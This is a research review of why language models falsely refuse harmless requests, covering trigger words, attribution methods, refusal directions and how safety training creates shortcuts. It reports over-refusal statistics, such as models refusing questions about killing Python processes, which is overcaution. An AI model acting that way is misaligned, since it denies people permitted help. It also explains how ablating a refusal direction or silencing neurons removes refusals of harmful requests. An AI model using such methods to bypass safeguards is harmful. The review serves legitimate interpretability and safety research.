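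The most convincing result comes from Xue and colleagues' variation on the remedy. When they replaced the matched examples with the rewordings that had lost up to one element, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56%. The most distant rewordings raised refusals to 60.34%, slightly worse than with Alpaca. All these examples came from the same requests and the same rewriting process, so closeness to the harmful training data appears to matter much more than the amount or style of the benign data. The main weakness is that the team counted refusals by searching for set phrases.

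### Refusals without a sensitive word

These experiments show that a prompt made of ordinary words can cause a refusal. A list of dangerous words therefore misses some triggers, even if every word on it causes refusals.

Xue and colleagues didn't measure how much each token contributed to the refusals, so their results don't show whether such a refusal is concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose the model refuses the harmless question about the filing cabinet. "Documents" could account for most of the refusal score, which would make the refusal as concentrated as one caused by "bomb", though the word is harder to guess. Or "explain", "access", "office" and "documents" could each contribute a little, with no small group of tokens deciding the refusal.

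The first row of rewordings replaces the opening "Explain the steps to" in the filing-cabinet example but keeps the cabinet, the documents and the office. Across the whole set, this kind of rewording lowered refusals by less than one percentage point. If a phrase like "Explain the steps to" were the main trigger, replacing it should have lowered refusals more. The objects and actions in a request seem more likely to be the main triggers, though the new openings also asked for instructions and might have had the same effect as the originals.

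Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the difference in refusal score between a prompt and a baseline, such as an empty prompt, among the prompt's tokens. If a model refuses by default, and would refuse an empty prompt almost as readily, the top-ranked token may account for 80% of a negligible difference. Anyone looking for triggers in a model like Xue and colleagues' should report the empty prompt's score first.

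### Attribution by sentence

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) compared whole sentences instead of words. Their benchmark, CB-Bench, has 150 groups of four requests, each made up of a question and a background sentence about the user's purpose. Each group has one harmful and one harmless question, and each question appears once with a sinister background and once with an innocent one. If the model's decision changes between two requests with the same question, the change has to come from the background.

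When Llama-3-8B answered a harmless question with an innocent background, it refused the same question with a sinister background 64.57% of the time. When it refused a harmful question with a sinister background, it answered the same question with an innocent background 17.86% of the time. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 18.49% and 68.60%. Some of the refusals may be reasonable, since the sinister backgrounds include confessions to crimes and a cautious developer might want a model to be wary of the person confessing.

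Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways, one of which taught it to reason about the consequences of answering. For the first six tokens of the response, they applied gradient × input to the output logits and summed the results separately for the background and the question. The model trained on consequences was the only one in which the question received a clearly higher positive total than the background. They concluded that this training leads the model to base its decisions on the question.

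The model's behaviour doesn't fit that conclusion very well. After the consequence training, the sinister background changed an answer to a refusal in 53.2% of eligible groups on CB-Bench, up from 26.0%. The question was identical in both versions, so the background still decided many cases. The training did reduce how often the model answered harmful questions with innocent backgrounds, from 60.6% to 16.7%, but it also made the model more cautious overall.

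The attribution method may be flawed. It explains the logits of the output, which may be an answer on one prompt and a refusal on another, so it doesn't use a single refusal score. Adding up the contributions of a sentence's tokens can also cancel large values of opposite sign, and the total doesn't show whether one word or twenty produced it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution captures only surface-level correlations. Deleting the background and checking whether the model's decision changed would have been a more direct test.

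### Necessary and sufficient triggers

Calling a word a trigger can mean that the model wouldn't have refused without it, or that the word is enough to make the model refuse. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, gave each token a separate score for each meaning. They worked on hate-speech detection, but the definitions carry over to refusal. Let $c$ be a prompt drawn at random from those similar to the one under study, let $f(c)$ be the model's decision, and let $a$ be the suspected trigger at position $i$ and $a'$ a replacement for it. Then

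$$\text{necessity} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = \text{answer} \,\big|\, c_i = a,\; f(c) = \text{refuse}\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = \text{refuse} \,\big|\, c_i = a',\; f(c) = \text{answer}\big)$$

A word's necessity is the chance that replacing it turns a refusal into an answer, and its sufficiency is the chance that inserting it turns an answer into a refusal. Both depend on which prompts the researcher counts as similar and which replacements the researcher allows. Replacing "kill" with "murder" would make "kill" look unnecessary, so the replacements should come from harmless text. Balkır and colleagues generated the replacements with a language model trained on inoffensive posts, which also kept most of the altered sentences reasonably fluent.

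In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, because most sentences that mention women are harmless.

A single attribution score can't separate these properties. Balkır and colleagues compared how two abusive-language classifiers treated the word "Muslims" in hateful sentences. The word's average SHAP score was almost the same in both, 0.39 and 0.37, but its sufficiency was 0.82 in the first and 0.41 in the second. The first classifier wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims, and the second 22%. Sufficiency is also the property that matters for false refusals.

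### Four hard cases

Homonyms are the easiest way to test whether a sensitive word triggers refusals by itself. A dangerous-sounding word used in a safe sense was enough to make Llama 2, with Meta's original instructions, fully or partly refuse 13 of the 25 XSTest questions of this kind. GPT-4 refused none. Llama 2 probably wouldn't have refused without the word, since a question about how to "stop" a Python process contains little reason to refuse. But Röttger and colleagues didn't test this, because their edits changed the words around the sensitive one.

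Even for one model, whether a word is enough to trigger a refusal can depend on text that the user never sees. Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon when it ran without Meta's instructions, but with them it claimed that the question was "not meaningful".

In questions where *a harmless object cancels a violent verb*, such as those about killing weeds or gutting a fish, the verb keeps its ordinary meaning and only the object makes the request safe. Llama 2 fully or partly refused 16 of 25 such questions with the original instructions and 6 without them. A model that reads these questions correctly needs both the violent verb and a human object to refuse the dangerous version. This is the "both needed" pattern, in which leave-one-out gives each of the two words the full score.

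A classifier that neglects the target of an insult can flag insults aimed at objects, such as a remark about hating cauliflower. Of Balkır and colleagues' six classifiers, the one in which identity words had the lowest necessity flagged 37% of these insults, while the one in which they had the highest necessity flagged none.

*Quoted and translated words* are harder because the dangerous content is present, but the user didn't write it or isn't endorsing it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, asked GPT-4 to tell the two apart in posts that rebutted hate speech or misinformation. It mistook mention for use in 20% of the hate speech rebuttals and 23.44% of the misinformation rebuttals. The study measured classification errors, not how often GPT-4 refused.

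Translation requests show that alarming words alone don't generally make a model refuse. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) took 100 passages from Swiss criminal rulings, mostly about sexual offences, selected from extracts that each contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. Five open models refused between 0% and 7.0% of requests to translate them. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used passages of genuinely harmful information, and nine leading models produced a harmful response to just over half of the translation requests.

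The rest of the request also affects whether quoted words cause a refusal. Llama 3.3 refused 1.9% of Wuhrmann and colleagues' translation requests when the output language was German and 13.6% when it was French. Both models that refused regularly were also more likely to refuse when the instruction was in the same language as the passage. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that the internal difference between refused and answered prompts in Llama-3.1-8B varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, so the task seems to influence how the model handles the words in a prompt.

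Wuhrmann and colleagues ran every request three times and attributed 27% of the variation in outcomes to random sampling. A model can also react to a word without refusing. Gemma 4 refused only 0.2% of the translations but added a warning or disclaimer to 26.5% of them.

Slurs may be an exception. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the models refused 44% of requests on average. The n-word "almost guaranteed refusal" even though the speakers weren't using it as an insult. That would make the word nearly sufficient for refusal in these interviews, but they also contained graphic accounts of violence, and the paper doesn't compare the same passage with and without the word. The word clearly wasn't necessary, since the most common reason given for refusing was the descriptions of violence.

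The last case is *harmful intent spread over a passage with no alarming word*. CB-Bench comes close to testing this with harmful questions that have neutral language and innocent backgrounds. Llama-3-8B still refused about 82% of these in the groups where it had refused the sinister version, so it can refuse without an openly malicious sentence. But many of the questions name a weapon, a drug or a method of breaking in, and those words could be triggering the refusals.

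A stricter test would use passages whose sentences are harmless individually but dangerous together. No single token in such a passage would be enough to justify a refusal. If the danger depended on every part of the plan, several tokens might be necessary, and leave-one-out would give many large contributions. If the passage repeated its important details, no token would be necessary, and the contributions would all be near zero. If an attribution assigned nearly the whole refusal to one or two words, either the attribution would be wrong or the model would be refusing for a bad reason.

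## How a few words reach the refusal decision inside the model

A model computes the first token of its reply at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template. For the word "bomb" in the user's message to make the model refuse, information about it has to reach that last token. In open models, researchers can trace this information by reading and changing activations along the way.

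Each token position has its own activation vector, which every layer updates by adding to it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. If $h_t^l$ is the activation at position $t$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{l}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward term (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) only transforms what has already reached position $t$. "Bomb" can therefore influence the last token only through attention, either directly or via the positions in between.

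In an early study, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's activations and concluded that the model learns ethical concepts in pretraining, before any safety training. According to the summary of their findings in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), the model first separates malicious requests from others, then forms emotional associations in the middle layers, which eventually shape a refusal in the usual style.

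### Swapping activations between prompts

Classifiers show what information an activation contains, but the model may not use it. *Activation patching* tests whether it does:

1. Take two prompts of equal length that differ in one word, such as a request to build a bomb and a request to build a cake.
2. Run the model on the bomb prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the cake prompt, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the stored one.
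4. Measure how much the refusal score changes.

If the model now refuses the cake request, the copied activation was enough to cause a refusal. Copying the activation from the cake prompt into the bomb prompt tests whether the original refusal depended on the activation it replaces.

Early experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat applied activation patching to 16 harmful and 16 harmless objects in the sentence "Tell me how to make a ...". As expected, patching an early layer at the object's position changed the refusal score because it changed the requested object, for example from a pie to a bomb. Patching a late layer at the last position also changed the score, as expected, because the reply was nearly determined there. But patching layers 5 to 15 at a bracket in the chat template, just after the user's message, also had a large effect. With that activation copied from a harmful prompt, the model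 refused to give a recipe for pie, although it still identified the request as being about pie. One refusal in these experiments warned about unhealthy eating habits.

Six attention heads accounted for much of the effect. Copying their outputs into harmless prompts could produce refusals, especially when the researchers doubled the outputs. Suppressing the heads did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so it must have had other routes to refusal.

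### From the sensitive word to the template

*How Alignment Routes* (2026) identifies an attention head in a Qwen model that concentrates on the sensitive word in politically sensitive prompts, but on punctuation in control prompts with the same syntax. The head is in layer 17, just after a topic-detection signal forms in layers 15 and 16. Several later heads amplify the signal while attending mostly to formatting tokens, which suggests that they collect information other components have already moved there.

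Attention weights alone wouldn't establish this, so the researchers also disabled the layer-17 head. The contributions of five of the six later heads they tested then fell, but only partly, so the later heads must receive some of their signal from elsewhere. Political topics may also follow a different route from requests for weapons.

For harmful requests, there is evidence from *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time:

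$$h \approx b + \sum_i A_i v_i$$

Each feature has a fixed vector $v_i$ and a strength $A_i$ that depends on the text, and $b$ is a constant. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as weapons or disease.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. The team treated the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some categories as harm features. The most influential harm features were active on words closely related to their subject.

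Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large weakened them by only 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would open with "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. Llama mostly kept refusing, as expected if harm features cause refusals by activating refusal features. In Gemma, the harm features had more influence on refusal that didn't depend on the refusal features.

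These percentages probably overstate how much the harm features normally contribute, because the intervention reversed the features' sign instead of setting them to zero. The labels are also rough, since a "harm" feature is any refusal-related feature that was missing from at least one of the seven categories. The candidates all came from features that pointed in nearly the same direction as refusal, so the search could have missed a feature for "bomb" that pointed elsewhere.

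Another study of Gemma-2-2B started from the refusal signal and used gradients to find earlier features that would increase it. For a request about hugging a person, the top features concerned sexual content and domination. One of the top features concerned infectious disease for a request about a lab experiment with a new bacterium, and scams for a request about getting a client to pay. Strengthening a feature made the model refuse a request it had previously answered, often for a reason that matched the feature, such as the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen. Features for greetings and farewells had the opposite effect on the hugging request. The researchers chose these three prompts because the model was close to the border between answering and refusing them, and didn't expect features to be as easy to interpret on other prompts.

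### One refusal direction or several

If features for bombs, scams and disease can all cause a refusal, they have to converge somewhere. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* proposed in 2024 that they converge on one direction in the residual stream. The researchers computed this direction, $r$, by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Averaging cancels most of what distinguishes one harmful prompt from another and leaves what they share. Removing the component along $r$ from the activations prevented refusals of harmful requests in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests.

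Researchers have since found other directions with similar effects. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several that are independent, meaning that removing one barely changes how strongly the model represents another. Each additional direction had less effect on refusal than the last, though still clearly more than a random vector. The model may have a limited number of independent directions, or the search may become harder as it excludes more of the directions already found.

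*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were close to perpendicular. A cosine of 0.5 is a strong resemblance in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions would have a cosine close to zero, although the paper emphasises how different the directions are. Moving activations along any of the directions also produced much the same trade-off between correct and false refusals. The paper's explanation is that all the categories share a core of features, while other features affect the style of the refusal.

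Intervening on a single direction $r$ is an effective way to control refusal, but $r$ doesn't capture everything that causes a refusal. If a researcher scores a prompt by its projection onto $r$, the score will understate the effect of a word that acts through another direction.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A difference of means can also mix the harmfulness of a request with the decision to refuse it, as probably happened at layer 7 of the model that Habibi and colleagues studied. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the models' mistakes to separate the two. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template that follows it. Both positions can receive information from the whole request.

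At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{refused}}$, and for harmless requests that it answered, $\mu_{\text{answered}}$. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered}})$$

At the last instruction token, the model's activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly answered a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

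The team also computed one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. To show that the directions do different things, the team added a question to each request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Qwen2 switch from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If both directions represented refusal, adding either one should have favoured "No". The refusal direction may just promote negative openings, which would fit the team's view that it carries a surface signal.

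This separation matters for false refusals. Zhao and colleagues took safe XSTest questions that the models had refused and classified them using only the activations at the last instruction token. The classifier labelled 100% of them harmless for Llama 2, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2. So a model can refuse a question about killing the lights even when its activation at the end of the question looks like that of a harmless request. One possible explanation is that attention heads that respond to the word "kill" pass information about it to the template, while the model's representation of the whole question has little effect on the decision.

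The distinction is less clear in some models. The same classifier correctly classified only 59.3% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 had answered and 54.6% of those that Qwen2 had answered. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* also found higher harmfulness scores for the XSTest questions that models refused than for those they answered, although the scores stayed below those of typical harmful prompts. An alarming word could raise the score, but not enough to make the whole question look harmful.

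The position of the refusal signal suggests that models need the template tokens to form the decision. Zhao and colleagues tested this by leaving out the tokens after the user's instruction. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models still refused most of the time, so some of the signal must be available earlier or form later. Input without the template is also unusual for a chat model, and this alone might have changed the models' behaviour.

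In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety decisions depend too heavily on information gathered in the template region. They call this *template-anchored safety alignment* and found it in a range of models. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* reports that a simple classifier predicted refusal with 93.1% accuracy from activations at the first assistant token, and that changing those activations could reverse the decision.

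The template affects attribution even though it is the same for every request. If researchers divide the refusal score among all the tokens, they may attribute much of it to template tokens that only store the decision. Keeping the template fixed and dividing the score among the user's words lets them see which words led to the decision.

### Which components write the refusal

Estimates of how many components take part in a refusal range from 0.1% to nearly half of the network, partly because researchers count different things. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, a 2026 conference paper, added the refusal direction to the outputs of selected attention and feed-forward components in four open models. The paper calls the mechanism sparse, although it includes 28% to 48% of the upstream components. Adding the direction to those components alone retained 88%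 to 101% of the full effect, and the components left out had little effect on their own. Within the selected components, steering needed about half of the residual stream's dimensions.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measures how much individual attention heads contribute to a refusal. The strongest head supplied 11.7% of the total, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. One of the top ten worked against refusal. Feed-forward layers supplied 38% of the signal at the position where the model decides whether to refuse. The paper concludes that the signal is spread widely and does not come from a small circuit of safety heads.

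Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, found much smaller groups of neurons with large effects on refusal. They silenced the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and benign prompts. This reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests from about 87% to 27%, averaged over eight chat models. The drop ranged from 32 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B to 85 in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper claims that refusals fell by more than half in every model, but its table shows smaller relative reductions in two of the eight.

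Fewer refusals also don't mean that the models fully answered all these requests. Herring and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, and when a judge model rated the responses for harmful content, the scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. Some of the neurons may therefore affect how a refusal is worded more than whether the model helps.

Most of the neurons were in the last tenth of the network, where signals from many words and attention heads have already been combined. Their small number therefore doesn't show that a refusal depends on few words.

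Herring and colleagues found neurons in similar places in base models that also distinguished harmful from benign prompts. Silencing these neurons mostly changed what the models wrote and had little effect on refusal. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B was a partial exception, since its refusal rate fell from 35.4% to 21.2%.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compares 18 base models with their chat versions. It measures how well a classifier can recognise harmful prompts from the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, and how much that output favours refusal words over compliance words. In all 36 models, harmfulness was easier to detect from attention outputs than from feed-forward outputs, especially in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, feed-forward layers contributed more than attention layers to the extra push towards refusal on harmful prompts.

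In the median chat model, the last quarter of the network supplied 63.86% of the positive feed-forward contribution, compared with 23.01% in the median base model. To check that the attention and later feed-forward steps are connected, the researchers altered attention outputs, which changed the refusal score. Restoring the later feed-forward outputs to their original values removed much of that change, while restoring later attention outputs removed much less.

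*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that feed-forward layers pushed towards refusal by similar amounts on harmful and harmless prompts, while attention supplied most of the difference between them. But it measured contributions to the refusal direction at an intermediate point in the network, while *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* measured support for particular words in the reply. Both results could hold if attention builds the refusal direction and late feed-forward layers convert it into support for words such as "I" or "Sorry". Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

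### When the mechanism depends on one word

A strong feature for a particular word can make that word dominate a refusal, but whether it does depends on the decision threshold. Suppose each word adds a strength $w_i$ to a harm signal, and the model refuses when the total $u$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Removing a word then prevents the refusal only if

$$w_i \geq u - \theta$$

The right-hand side is the margin by which the prompt exceeds the threshold.

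Suppose the threshold is 3 and three words have strengths of 4, 1 and 1. The total is 6, which leaves a margin of 3, so only removing the strongest word stops the refusal. That word supplies two thirds of the harm signal, but it accounts for the entire effect on the decision when words are removed one at a time. The threshold therefore makes the refusal look more concentrated in one word than the harm signal is.

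Other strengths reproduce the patterns from the two-token example. If two words each have strength 4, either is enough for a refusal, but if several weak words together only just pass the threshold, removing any one of them prevents the refusal. A real model responds more gradually, but the same word could still be decisive in a borderline request and redundant in a blatantly harmful one.

Attention can concentrate the refusal decision on even fewer words when a head attends mostly to one sensitive token, as the layer-17 head in the Qwen model appears to do. When the danger comes from a combination, such as "blow up" and "house", a single feature at a later position may represent it, but the refusal still depends on both parts.

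If the constant push from feed-forward layers is present in both harmful and harmless prompts, it brings every request closer to the refusal threshold, whatever its wording. A small contribution from "kill" could then make a model refuse, even though most of the refusal signal doesn't come from that word.

### Reasoning models and the first generated token

Models that reason before answering have to carry the refusal signal through a chain of thought. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied three such models, R1-8B, R1-7B and R1-14B, made by training Llama and Qwen models on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They compared these with ordinary chat models from the same families.

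From attention heads that support refusal in a chat model, they derived a refusal vector $v_l$ for each layer. They then measured the average projection onto these vectors at every token position:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t} \cdot v_l$$

The vectors also affected the reasoning models. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, strengthening the signal lowered R1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 45% to 21%, and weakening it raised the rate to 75%.

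While reading harmful prompts, the reasoning models' refusal signals were partly in line with the chat models'. At the first generated token, the chat models' signal stayed strong while the reasoning models' dropped. *First Token Matters* calls this *onset refusal collapse* and measures it as the increase in the gap between the two models' signals from the last prompt token to the first generated one, divided by the signals' average size. Over 100 harmful prompts, the collapse was 189% for R1-8B, 100% for R1-14B and 20% for R1-7B. R1-8B's signal also dropped on harmless prompts.

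Making the model's reasoning begin with the single token "Safety" reduced R1-8B's rate of harmful answers on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 37.38% to 4.47%, and R1-7B's from 49.20% to 20.13%. Longer openings, up to "Let's think about safety first.", gave no consistent further improvement. Adding the refusal vectors at the first generated token, instead of inserting a word, lowered the rates to 7.35% for R1-8B and 15.02% for R1-7B.

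These results show that changing the first token can have a large effect on the final answer. They are weaker evidence that the drop in the refusal signal caused the harmful answers, because "Safety" also gives the model a topic to reason about. An unrelated opening word would have been a useful control. The eight-token opening also raised R1-8B's error rate on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4%.

The researchers tested the effect of position using a learned vector instead of a word. Placed at the start of the reasoning, the vector reduced R1-8B's harmful answers to 2.2%, while one trained the same way but placed at the front of the prompt left them at 41.9%.

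The drop may partly reflect a delay in the refusal decision. R1-8B and R1-7B nearly always began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that in six Qwen reasoning models, harmfulness remained readable throughout the chain of thought, but the feed-forward layers pushed only weakly towards refusal until just before the visible answer, when the push rose sharply. A low refusal signal at the first reasoning token therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model will comply.

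*First Token Matters* also used integrated gradients to measure how much each prompt token contributed to the first generated token. It classified prompt tokens as harmful, such as "bomb", or structural, such as the instruction word "Write" or a newline. The table gives the average rank of the first harmful token, where 1 is the largest contribution, and the largest contribution from a structural token divided by the largest from a harmful token. Results are grouped by whether a reasoning model's full response was a refusal or a harmful answer.

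| Model | Outcome group | First harmful rank | Structural ÷ harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Eventual refusal | 5.32 | 1.87 |
| Chat | Harmful answer | 5.63 | 2.19 |
| Reasoning | Eventual refusal | 4.38 | 3.28 |
| Reasoning | Harmful answer | 3.72 | 3.50 |

Harmful words ranked earlier in the reasoning models, but structural tokens outweighed them by a larger margin. The paper infers that these models detect the harmful words and then prioritize the instruction to respond.

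The comparison between models is less secure than the table makes it look, because the attributions explain opposite scores. The score was the logit of "Sorry" minus that of "Okay" for the chat models, and "Okay" minus "Sorry" for the reasoning models. If the ranking keeps the sign of each contribution, a high rank for "bomb" in a reasoning model means that the word made "Okay" more likely, the opposite of what we would expect if the model treated the word as a sign of danger. If the ranking uses absolute values, it doesn't show which of the two openings the word made more likely. The reasoning models' figures are also similar for eventual refusals and harmful answers, as one would expect when both begin with "Okay".

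The chat models' figures are more relevant to ordinary refusals. Even in those models, the largest contribution from a structural token was about twice the largest from a harmful one, so a few tokens could dominate the score without including the alarming word. Deleting "bomb" and "detailed" separately from the same request would help show whether this ranking reflects what causes the refusal, but the paper doesn't report a deletion test.

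## Why safety training makes models depend on a few words

A threshold can turn a small push from one word into a refusal, but it doesn't explain why "kill" pushes towards refusal so strongly. Base models have little tendency to refuse, so the push probably comes from safety training. Kim and Kim and Liu and colleagues both argue that this training teaches models a *shortcut*, a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason it is right. The full argument has four premises:

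1. In the training data, requests with sensitive words such as "kill" nearly always come with a refusal.
2. The refusals are nearly identical, so a model can produce them without using much of the request.
3. Training picks up simple features, such as a single word, before complicated ones, such as what the user wants.
4. Once the simple features give the right response to almost every training example, the loss is low and little pressure remains to learn the user's intent.

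### How a word can crowd out the intent

A toy model shows how these premises fit together. Suppose a model gives each prompt a refusal score

$$u = a w + b c$$

where $w$ is 1 if the prompt contains an alarming word and −1 if it doesn't. The user's intent, $c$, is 0.2 if it is harmful and −0.2 if it is harmless. These values are smaller because intent is harder to read from the text, which makes it a weaker signal. Training adjusts the weights $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. If $y$ is 1 for prompts the model should refuse and −1 for prompts it should answer, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yu})$, and each prompt changes the weights in proportion to

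$$\Delta a \propto \frac{y w}{1 + e^{yu}}, \qquad \Delta b \propto \frac{y c}{1 + e^{yu}}$$

Suppose every harmful prompt in the training data contains an alarming word and no harmless prompt does. Then $yw$ is always 1 and $yc$ is always 0.2, so $a$ grows five times as fast as $b$. When the scores reach 5 and −5, $a$ is about 4.8 and $b$ is about 0.96. The model then gets every training prompt right, and each prompt changes the weights only about 1/75 as much as it did at the start.

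If a user then asks how to kill a Python process, $w$ is 1 and $c$ is −0.2, so the score is 4.6 and the chance of refusal is 99%. Adding this question to the training data with a proper answer would restart the learning, because the model's prediction is so wrong that this one example changes the weights as much as about 150 of the others. That may be why 248 matched examples had more effect than 22,000 generic ones in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

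In the toy model, intent is a weak signal, which may be wrong for a language model already trained on much of the web. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations at the end of a question often look harmless even when the model goes on to refuse. If intent is that easy to detect, something other than a weak signal must explain why the model relies on the word.

The premise about word frequencies is plausible, but neither paper measures it directly. Kim and Kim don't report how often words like "kill" appeared in their 1,024 ordinary instructions. If "kill" appeared in only one of those instructions and in 51 of their 256 harmful requests, 98% of the training prompts containing it would lead to a refusal.

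### Removing the stock refusal

Kim and Kim test the premise about near-identical refusals in their main experiment. Their safety examples come from a public dataset in which 1,922 of 2,163 responses (89%) begin with a refusal and then give a reason. They had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrite the responses in several ways without changing the requests. They then fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B model separately on each set.

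The table gives compliance rates in percent. OKTest is a set of harmless questions like those in XSTest, and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful requests.

| Training response to harmful requests | XSTest, safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason, then refusal | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
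| One of 15 refusals, then reason | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| First sentence of the reason only | 74 | 65 | 2 | 5 |

Removing the stock refusal raised compliance on XSTest's safe questions from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. With GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of Llama-3.3-70B, the MaliciousInstruct rate rose only from 0% to 2%. On four further tests of harmful and adversarially worded requests, the model trained only on reasons complied 20% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the model trained on refusals and reasons.

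The length of the training responses doesn't explain the difference. Training on the first sentence of a reason led to 74% compliance on XSTest, compared with 48% for training on a refusal on its own, although the two are about the same length (98 and 89 characters).

The "Thank you for asking!" result is more surprising, because the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Kim and Kim added it only to the responses to harmful requests, and compliance on XSTest fell to 44%, almost as low as with an apology. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with this phrase thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty.

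Whether the opening is fixed seems to matter more than whether it is a refusal. If every response to a harmful request starts the same way, the model can learn a single decision about whether to use that opening, then continue with a warning. Without a shared opening, the model has to base its first words on the request, for example by starting with an explanation that counterfeiting money is illegal.

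Varying the refusal helped less consistently. Using 15 phrasings of the refusal raised Llama's compliance on XSTest to 55%, but Gemma-2-9B's stayed at 44%. Mistral-7B answered more safe questions, but its compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests also rose, from 1% to 10%.

The judge's instructions probably inflate the measured benefit of removing the refusal. For the harmless questions, the judge had to count any response containing a refusal or disclaimer as a refusal, even if the response went on to answer. A model that says "I'm sorry, but" and then explains how to shoot a goal in football would fail. Kim and Kim checked this judge against human labels, but only on responses from the model trained on reasons alone, which was the least likely to apologise. The "Thank you for asking!" model also had low compliance, even though its opening isn't a refusal or a disclaimer, so this rule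 probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The experiment is small, but the result held when Kim and Kim varied the number of safety examples and the size of the model. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, Llama's XSTest compliance fell from 48% to 16% after training on refusals only, but barely changed after training on reasons only (71% and 70%). Training on reasons also worked better than training on refusals in models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. But Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the safe questions, so these models refuse more safe questions than a finished product does. Meta doesn't publish its training data in enough detail to explain why.

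Another test, by Kim and Kim, complicates the argument about training. They gave base models with no safety training a few example conversations in the prompt, including some safety examples, without changing the weights. Llama answered 81% of XSTest's safe questions when the safety examples gave only reasons, but 52% when they also contained a refusal. Since the weights didn't change, neither the order in which a model learns features during training nor a low training loss can explain that gap. Base models continue patterns in their input, and a stock phrase may simply be an easy pattern to continue.

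### Which words the two models react to

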